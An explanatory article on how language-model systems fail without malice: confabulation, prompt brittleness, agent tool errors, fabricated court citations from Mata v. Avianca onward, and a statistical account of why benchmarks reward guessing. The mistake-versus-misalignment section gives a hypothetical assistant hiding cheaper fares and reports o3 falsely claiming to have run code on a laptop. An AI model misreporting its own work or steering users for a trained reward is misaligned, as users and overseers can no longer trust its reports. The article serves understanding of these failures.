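# How language-model systems fail without malice: confabulation, brittleness and errors with tools

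## What it means for a language model to fail without intent

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many tools for programming, research and office work. These systems make errors that neither the developer nor the user wants. A chatbot may cite a court judgment that doesn't exist, or answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user rephrases it. A chatbot with access to other software may delete a file that its user needed.

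The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, classifies such errors as malfunctions and treats malicious use separately. According to the report, current techniques can lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text, producing the answer one token at a time.

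Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. One run in five will then name the wrong city, although neither the question nor the model has changed. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, "Canberra" rises to about 0.94. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most probable token.

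A language model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request, although it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was ordinary computer arithmetic. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because the chips round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to decide between two nearly tied tokens. When the order of addition was kept constant,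 all 1,000 texts came out the same, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the difference did no harm there. Such differences can matter more in reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a small early difference can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS) reports that minor rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of reasoning and changed how often the final answer was right.

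The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers show the model a vast number of documents and adjust it to predict how each one continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple exercise teaches the model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for instance, a model needs some grasp of multiplication. It also learns to continue novels and web forum quarrels, where what comes next may have little to do with truth.

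Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. They can also reward answers that pass an automatic check in tasks such as mathematics and programming. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic view the result as still a predictor, now predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, would write, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Either way, the model still produces its reply token by token, and the basic loop has no step for looking up a fact before stating it.

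### Confabulation

Confabulation is a false statement that a model produces fluently and confidently, with no aim to deceive. Most people call it hallucination. The US standards body NIST uses "confabulation" in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It says the problem arises because models imitate the statistical patterns of their training data, which produces some statements that are true and others that merely resemble true ones. Training and testing can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. NIST also applies the word to output that contradicts the user's request or the model's own earlier statements.

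In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. They concede that this word is less widely understood and less evocative. *Confabulation* (2024) points out that it is also still a human analogy. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, patients and models behave alike in filling gaps with something coherent, but they do so by quite different mechanisms.

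Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets and, under identical instructions, sometimes gives the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term in nearly the opposite way, counting an error as confabulation only if it persists whatever one changes at the time of use. The broader NIST sense covers both and is more useful for describing incidents, because there is usually a single false statement on record and no chance to run the model again.

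Even the broad sense leaves out several things that look the same to a reader:

- Outdated information. A model's training data stop at some date. If it gives last year's train times, it is repeating something that was once true. If it has no times at all and makes some up, that is confabulation.
- Faulty reasoning. The model has the right facts and draws the wrong conclusion, for example by adding up two journey times incorrectly. A related human error is to answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, while knowing perfectly well that the ark was Noah's.
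- Lying. The model produces a statement in pursuit of some goal although it has information that the statement is false.

The remedy depends on the kind of error. A search tool can supply current train times but will do little for bad arithmetic. Repeating a question exposes an arbitrary answer because the answer will vary, but it does not expose an error that the model makes the same way every time. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, note this limit of detectors that look for inconsistency. They also cite a philosophical objection to terms like "hallucination" and "confabulation", which holds that the model neither misperceives nor misremembers but is indifferent to truth.

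### Brittleness

A system is brittle when input changes that should not matter cause large changes in its performance. Brittleness to the wording, layout or order of a request is usually called prompt sensitivity. The *International AI Safety Report* lists inconsistent output for similar or identical inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems.

Brittleness concerns how a model's answers change when the wording of a request changes. It is separate from the effects of sampling and rounding, which can produce different answers to identical requests. Every token of a request affects the probabilities of the reply, including tokens that a human reader would skip over, such as a line break or a polite opening. The shift is usually too small to notice, but the answer may flip when two answers are close in probability or when the new wording resembles a different kind of document from the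 training data. Anyone who tests for brittleness therefore has to run each wording many times to avoid mistaking a chance difference between two runs for an effect of the wording.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools such as a search engine, file editor or database, and taking in the results. The model can use a tool only by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result.

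A hypothetical assistant has access to a railway booking site. Its user writes, "Move my Friday trip to London to the first train after 8, and tell me if I can get a refund." The loop might run as follows.

1. The model writes a tool call to search Friday's timetable.
2. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the context, which is the text from which the model computes its next token.
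3. From this longer context the model writes the next tool call, perhaps to buy a seat on the 8:12.
4. The software adds the booking site's confirmation or error message to the context, and the model writes either another call or a reply to the user.

If the search results contained no refund rules, the model may confabulate and write in its reply that the ticket is refundable until departure, because such messages often say that. The model is brittle if rewording the request changes which train it picks, so that "the first train after 8" leads to the 8:12 but "the earliest one past eight" leads to a train at 20:05. It makes an error with tools if it cancels the old ticket before it buys the new one. The 8:12 may sell out in between, leaving the traveller with no seat on any train.

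A false sentence about refunds does damage only if the traveller relies on it, whereas the cancellation takes effect at once. The *International AI Safety Report* regards agents as a heightened risk because they act on their own, which gives people less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm. The loop can also carry an error forward. If the first search used the wrong date, that date stays in the context, and later tool calls may reuse it.

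### Mistake, misuse and misalignment

By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where a person applies the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and criticised it for considering only the last step in the causal chain. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off that feature because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. People may therefore be responsible for a failure even if it involved no malice.

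Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, in effect split the accidents in two by asking whether the system knew what it was doing. Their terms sort harm by who, if anyone, means it:

- In misuse, it is the user, who deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's wishes. A thief tells the booking assistant to buy tickets with stolen card numbers.
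- In misalignment, it is the system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The assistant hides the cheaper fares because its training happened to reward expensive sales.
- In a mistake, it is nobody. The system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when the assistant cancels a ticket too early.

A fourth heading, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. A single incident can fall under more than one heading. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity. Attacks are a different problem. They include jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get around a model's restrictions, and planted instructions, which an attacker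 hides in material that the model will retrieve.

The distinction between mistake and misalignment depends on the word "knowing", which Shah and colleagues use much more broadly than usual. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that is therefore present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. A mistake has an extrinsic reason, which lies outside the system and its training, as when an assistant jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

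A case involving OpenAI's model o3 is harder to classify than the funeral joke. Researchers found that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, a laptop that did not exist. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to pre-training, because the model learned from text that is mostly by and about people, who do have laptops. A programmer who believed the claim might release code that nobody had tested. In everyday terms, the claim looks like confabulation and therefore a mistake, since there is no sign of a plan to deceive. But the false claim stems from the training data, and a probe might well find that the model contains the information that it is a program without a laptop. On the wide definition, the claim would then count as misalignment.

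A transcript cannot settle the question, because the words are the same either way. This problem is not limited to o3. Müller and colleagues review research which found that larger models have usable internal signals of how uncertain their answers are. If such a signal counts as knowledge, many ordinary confabulations would move from one category to the other, even though no person or model meant harm.

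## Invented court cases in legal filings, 2023 to 2026

Courts keep an unusually full public record of confabulation. Lawyers cite earlier decisions when they argue a point of law, and the other side has good reason to look them up. If a decision turns out not to exist, the judge may explain in writing how it got into the filing. In the United States, a citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A language model is trained on many such citations and can write new ones that look right, whether or not the decisions exist.

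### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year limit for claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, describes their next steps almost day by day.

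Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and took it for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT did so in general terms and named no cases. Schwartz then typed requests like "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT wrote summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had made.

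Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and at some point he searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and found nothing. He later testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

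After his own search also failed, Castel ordered the lawyers in April to produce nine of the decisions. They submitted copies or excerpts of eight and said they could not find the ninth. ChatGPT had made up six of the eight. The text of *Varghese* begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It bears the names of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court, and quotes other decisions that don't exist. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

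Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial legal databases. That answer was a second confabulation, and it shows why asking a chatbot to confirm its own citation does not verify it.

The lawyers did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and he wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. He punished them for bad faith. LoDuca had signed two filings without any inquiry and had lied about a vacation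 to gain time, and Schwartz had not disclosed his failed search.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may explain the filing of 1 March, but it explains the next twelve weeks less well. Schwartz said that until May he couldn't fathom ChatGPT producing fictitious cases, a claim Castel called "highly dubious".

The harms Castel listed included the time wasted by the opponent and the court, and the client's lost chance to rely on real precedents. Invented cases can also spread. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm listed three of the invented cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, then noticed the error and corrected it.

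### What the count of cases measures

The case got worldwide attention. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, and he called that assumption naive.

His post pointed to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the Paris-based researcher and law lecturer Damien Charlotin. Around that time, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported that it held 129 cases from 12 countries, with more than 30 added in May 2025. By late December it held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page showed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*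 (2026) reported 1,545 on 4 June. The latest available figure comes from Vaquill, a legal software vendor, which found 2,184 cases on the page as updated on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

These figures work out to about five new cases a day from January to October 2026, compared with fewer than three a day in the second half of 2025. The total is still growing fast, but the daily rate has levelled off. That could mean a smaller share of AI users are making the mistake, or only that one researcher can process about five cases a day.

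The database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions, described as a judgment call, for decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern false citations, but some concern other material. In an April 2023 case from Brazil, a lawyer had filed a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

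People without a lawyer submit many of these filings. Three of five entries dated April to June 2023 involved people representing themselves, and the other two, *Mata* and the Brazilian case, involved lawyers. A study at Stanford CIS, a university centre for technology law, covered only American entries involving lawyers. It also left out a hearing at which judges sharply questioned a lawyer about invented material, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

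A case therefore reaches the list only if somebody uses a model, the model invents something, the user fails to notice, an opponent or judge does notice, a court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of it. If twice as many people drafted their filings with chatbots, the count could double even though the models had not changed. The count could also rise while the number of errors fell, if models improved but courts began to check every citation. Nobody can calculate an error rate for models or lawyers from the 2,184 cases, because the number of AI-assisted filings in which every citation was correct is unknown.

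National lists have the same limits. English barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth case in October 2026, but the total includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

### Tracing a false citation to its source

An English judgment of 29 October 2026, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), shows that a court may need to know very little about where a false citation came from. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had charged a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. His solicitors asked for a review. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes what followed. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written reasons cited a decision called *R v J*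 three times. A more senior colleague confirmed the decision to continue six days later. The CPS disclosed the written record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, and they found that *R v J* did not exist.

The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. Neil Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. The issue was whether the principles were wrong in law, and the judges had already rejected the criticisms of them. They did not say how *R v J* had got into the record. The claim that AI was involved comes from the *Guardian*, which, according to Bot Mutiny, understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

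Unlike in *Mata*, the false citation was in an internal document that guided a decision about a child. It stayed there for more than five months and came to light because the boy was challenging the decision in court and his lawyers read the record closely. Such errors would be much harder to find in decisions that nobody challenges.

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief in a criminal appeal that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer agreed that the cases did not exist, admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how they got into the brief. But she said that no generative AI had been used to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where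 the cases came from.

The firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its public list of AI failures and entered generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America points out that this broke the list's published rule, which excludes judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. The entry did report the lawyer's denial accurately.

The denial proves little either way. Earlier in 2026, the same court had heard *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal with similar defects. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* recounts that a justice asked the lawyer directly whether he had used AI. He said no, then admitted days later that he had. Even then, the court's ruling described the brief only as "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). A denial may also be honest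 even when an error came from AI. A lawyer could write every sentence herself but copy a reference from an AI summary at the top of a search page, or from a colleague who had done so. Nothing shows that this happened in *Smith*, but it would fit what the lawyer said.

### Retrieval, and real cases misdescribed

Retrieval is one technical way to reduce invented cases. Before the model answers, software uses the question to search a collection, such as a database of judgments, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's context. The model then writes its answer from the question and those passages. It is less likely to invent a case because it can copy the name and reference of a real decision.

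Legal research tools that retrieve real cases can still make errors. The search may miss the decisive case or return one that a higher court has overturned. The model may misread a passage, or fill a gap in the passages with something from its training. *Hallucination Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, measured how often leading AI tools for legal research hallucinate. Systems with retrieval still did so at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study is too old to describe the tools on sale in December 2026, and its rates don't measure the share of court filings that contain an error, since a careful lawyer would catch some of the errors first. But they do show that access to real cases did not make those products reliable enough to use unchecked.

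Retrieval also does more against some errors than others. The papers in *Mata* contained at least three kinds:

- An invented case. *Varghese* does not exist, and its reference belongs to an unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. Anyone who looks up the reference will see the problem.
- A real name with a false reference. There is a *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1996, but not at the place given, and it does not discuss the bankruptcy rule. A reader who searches by name will find a case and may stop there.
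- A real case misdescribed. *In re Rimstat* exists exactly where the *Varghese* text puts it. The text cites it on bankruptcy, whereas the decision is about sanctions for misconduct by lawyers. Only somebody who opens it and reads it will notice.

Misdescription of genuine cases was a substantial part of the problem in *Mata*. Castel found that, of the genuine decisions cited in the March filing, one supported the point it was cited for, another did so in part, and the rest did not. Schwartz had confirmed on his firm's database that two of ChatGPT's cases existed, but this did not show what they had decided. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones.

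A retrieval system that works as intended should produce few invented cases like *Varghese*, but it can still misdescribe many real ones like *Rimstat*. Misdescribed cases are also less likely to enter the statistics, because they look like ordinary bad advocacy, whereas a nonexistent case makes a judge suspect AI. Lawyers misstated precedents long before chatbots, and Castel cites an earlier lawyer who altered the sense of a ruling by liberal use of ellipses.

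### Sanctions, certificates and citation checks

Courts have mostly responded by punishing the person who signed the filing, and some penalties go well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed one petition and struck a response in another case, as Kyra Buckley (2026) reports in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had been dishonest about four invented cases but had also neglected clients and represented them incompetently, so her suspension does not show the usual penalty for a false citation alone.

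Dismissing an appeal hurts the client, who may not have known how the lawyer did the research. Professional discipline doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, but some courts have penalized them in other ways. In a Maine case from June 2023, the court dismissed a self-represented party's complaint and ordered that party to pay the other side's legal costs.

Some courts try to keep invented cases out of filings by requiring certification. The federal trial court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief since December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The signatory must state either that no generative AI was used in drafting or that a human verified all the generated text, including the citations. Another state's new rule, quoted by UNC Law Library, calls for filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which also covers at least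 some errors in citing real cases.

These certificates add less than they seem to. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law. LoDuca also swore to the truth of a filing without having read the cases it cited. A certificate about drafting may not cover a reference copied from an AI search summary. Still, the certificates remind hurried lawyers of their duty when they sign and make it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

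Software can check whether a citation leads to a case with the right name. Charlotin, an expert on the problem, also has a commercial interest in it because he sells such a tool, PelAIkan. An existence check would have exposed all six invented decisions in *Mata* within minutes, but Schwartz had in effect run one on *Varghese* and ignored the result. Checking what a case decided is harder to automate because the software has to interpret the judgment, and if it uses a language model for that, it can make the same kind of mistake. Citation checkers also can't catch inventions that aren't citations. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT made up police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

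There is little evidence on whether any of these remedies reduces the number of false citations. The count rose while use of AI grew and judges learned what to look for, so neither that rise nor the steadier pace of 2026 shows whether sanctions work. A better test would be to draw a random sample of filings from before and after a court adopted a certification rule, look up every citation, and compare the change with that in a similar court without the rule. This would also show how many false citations nobody had caught.

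## The statistical explanation of why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of why a program trained on real court decisions invents cases, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

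The statistical explanation has two parts. Pre-training would lead to false answers even if every training document were true, because some facts follow no pattern. The false answers then survive post-training because most tests of language models give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

### From writing statements to checking them

A language model that wrote only true statements could also serve as a fact checker, because anyone could test a statement by seeing whether the model gave it a high probability. So if a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones in some area, it will probably write false ones there. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality.

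They start from a finite collection of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. A checker has to sort a pile of them. Half the pile consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked at random with equal chances. The checker accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. For any model,

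err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the checker sorts wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors in the collection.
- δ is a gap between two totals for the texts that the checker accepts: the probability that the model gives them, and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

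The proof considers the checker's two possible mistakes, one of which is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, and the checker accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as the checker accepts them.

The checker's other mistake is to reject a valid text. The fraction of the training distribution that falls below the threshold is twice the share of the pile that the checker wrongly rejects. The model writes below-threshold texts equally often, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the below-threshold output must be errors. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

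If the training data omit a person's birthday, a model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365. Of the 365 possible answers, 364 are wrong, which sets the checker's threshold at 1/364. Every date falls just below that threshold, so the checker rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong about exactly half the pile, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so a checker makes few mistakes and models rarely misspell words.

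The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between confidence and how often one is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, and training would tend to find that adjustment. A small δ doesn't require much knowledge, though, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

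The proof assumes that the training distribution contains no errors. Real training text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the model's error rate further. The proof does not depend on how the model works inside, so it covers any program fitted to a body of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are an example of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. In their simplified setting, each question has one correct answer, which nature draws at random from a set of possibilities without regard to any other question. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

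err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of the examples are singletons, a calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of such questions wrong. The "about" depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples the first two corrections come to one percentage point, leaving a floor of 19%. With a million they come to twelve points, and the floor drops to 8%. The authors also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is barely above sr, so nobody could prove a much higher floor in this setting.

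A model that memorised every training example would correctly give the birthdays it had seen only once, but it would still make errors about people who never appear in the data. The proof therefore doesn't require models to get these singletons wrong. Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species so far, roughly one in five of the next birds should belong to a species not yet on the list.

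The singleton rate is also a share of examples, not of people. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements about birthdays, covering 200 people once each and 100 people eight times each. Two-thirds of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The predicted error rate assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so somebody who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

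*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, cites an experimental study by Miao and Kearns as largely corroborating the link between singletons, calibration and false answers. It also discusses an error that the singleton rate does not explain. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times, in reference lists, CVs and announcements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same explanation may apply to court decisions, which later judgments cite repeatedly. Schwartz's request in *Mata* to "show me more cases" may also have failed because no real cases made his point.

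No method can work out an unrecorded birthday, but other errors come from using a method that doesn't suit the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, got the correct answer of one by spelling the word out.

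### How a model can escape the bound

The inequality describes base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Such a model can still avoid errors if it is uncalibrated. Suppose the training text always answers a question about a birthday with a date, but a model always replies "I don't know". The model makes no errors, but its δ is 1 because it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text. The right-hand side of the inequality then falls below zero.

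Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. A calibrated base model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does, but not necessarily on the questions it cannot answer. Suppose half the questions about obscure people in the training text were answered with a date and half with "I don't know". The model could reproduce that proportion when asked about a person who does not appear in the text, and half its replies would still be guesses.

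Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. Their example is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never confabulates, but few people would want it as an assistant. In practice, post-training changes calibration. Before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards they matched less well. Losing calibration allows a model to abstain more, but can also make it overconfident.

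### Tests that reward a guess

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance c of answering a question correctly, its expected score is c if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know". Answering is therefore better whenever c is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with one chance in 365 of being right.

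Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that a less reliable model can score higher on accuracy. In tests for the *Nature* version, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

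Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for an answer is then

c − (1−c) × t/(1−t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1−t gives c(1−t) > (1−c)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −ct leaves c > t. To get the best score, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The table shows this calculation for three levels of confidence.

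| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2. Its formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. Some human exams have also penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's JEE entrance exam for engineers.

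Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The more unusual proposals are to state the penalty in the question and to apply it to benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often abstains does best when the penalty is harsh and one that often guesses does best when it is mild, so the ranking depends on information the models weren't given. Stating the penalty allows one model to do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

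### Would different tests produce different models?

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models released in 2025, using a simple safeguard against confabulation. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

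| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

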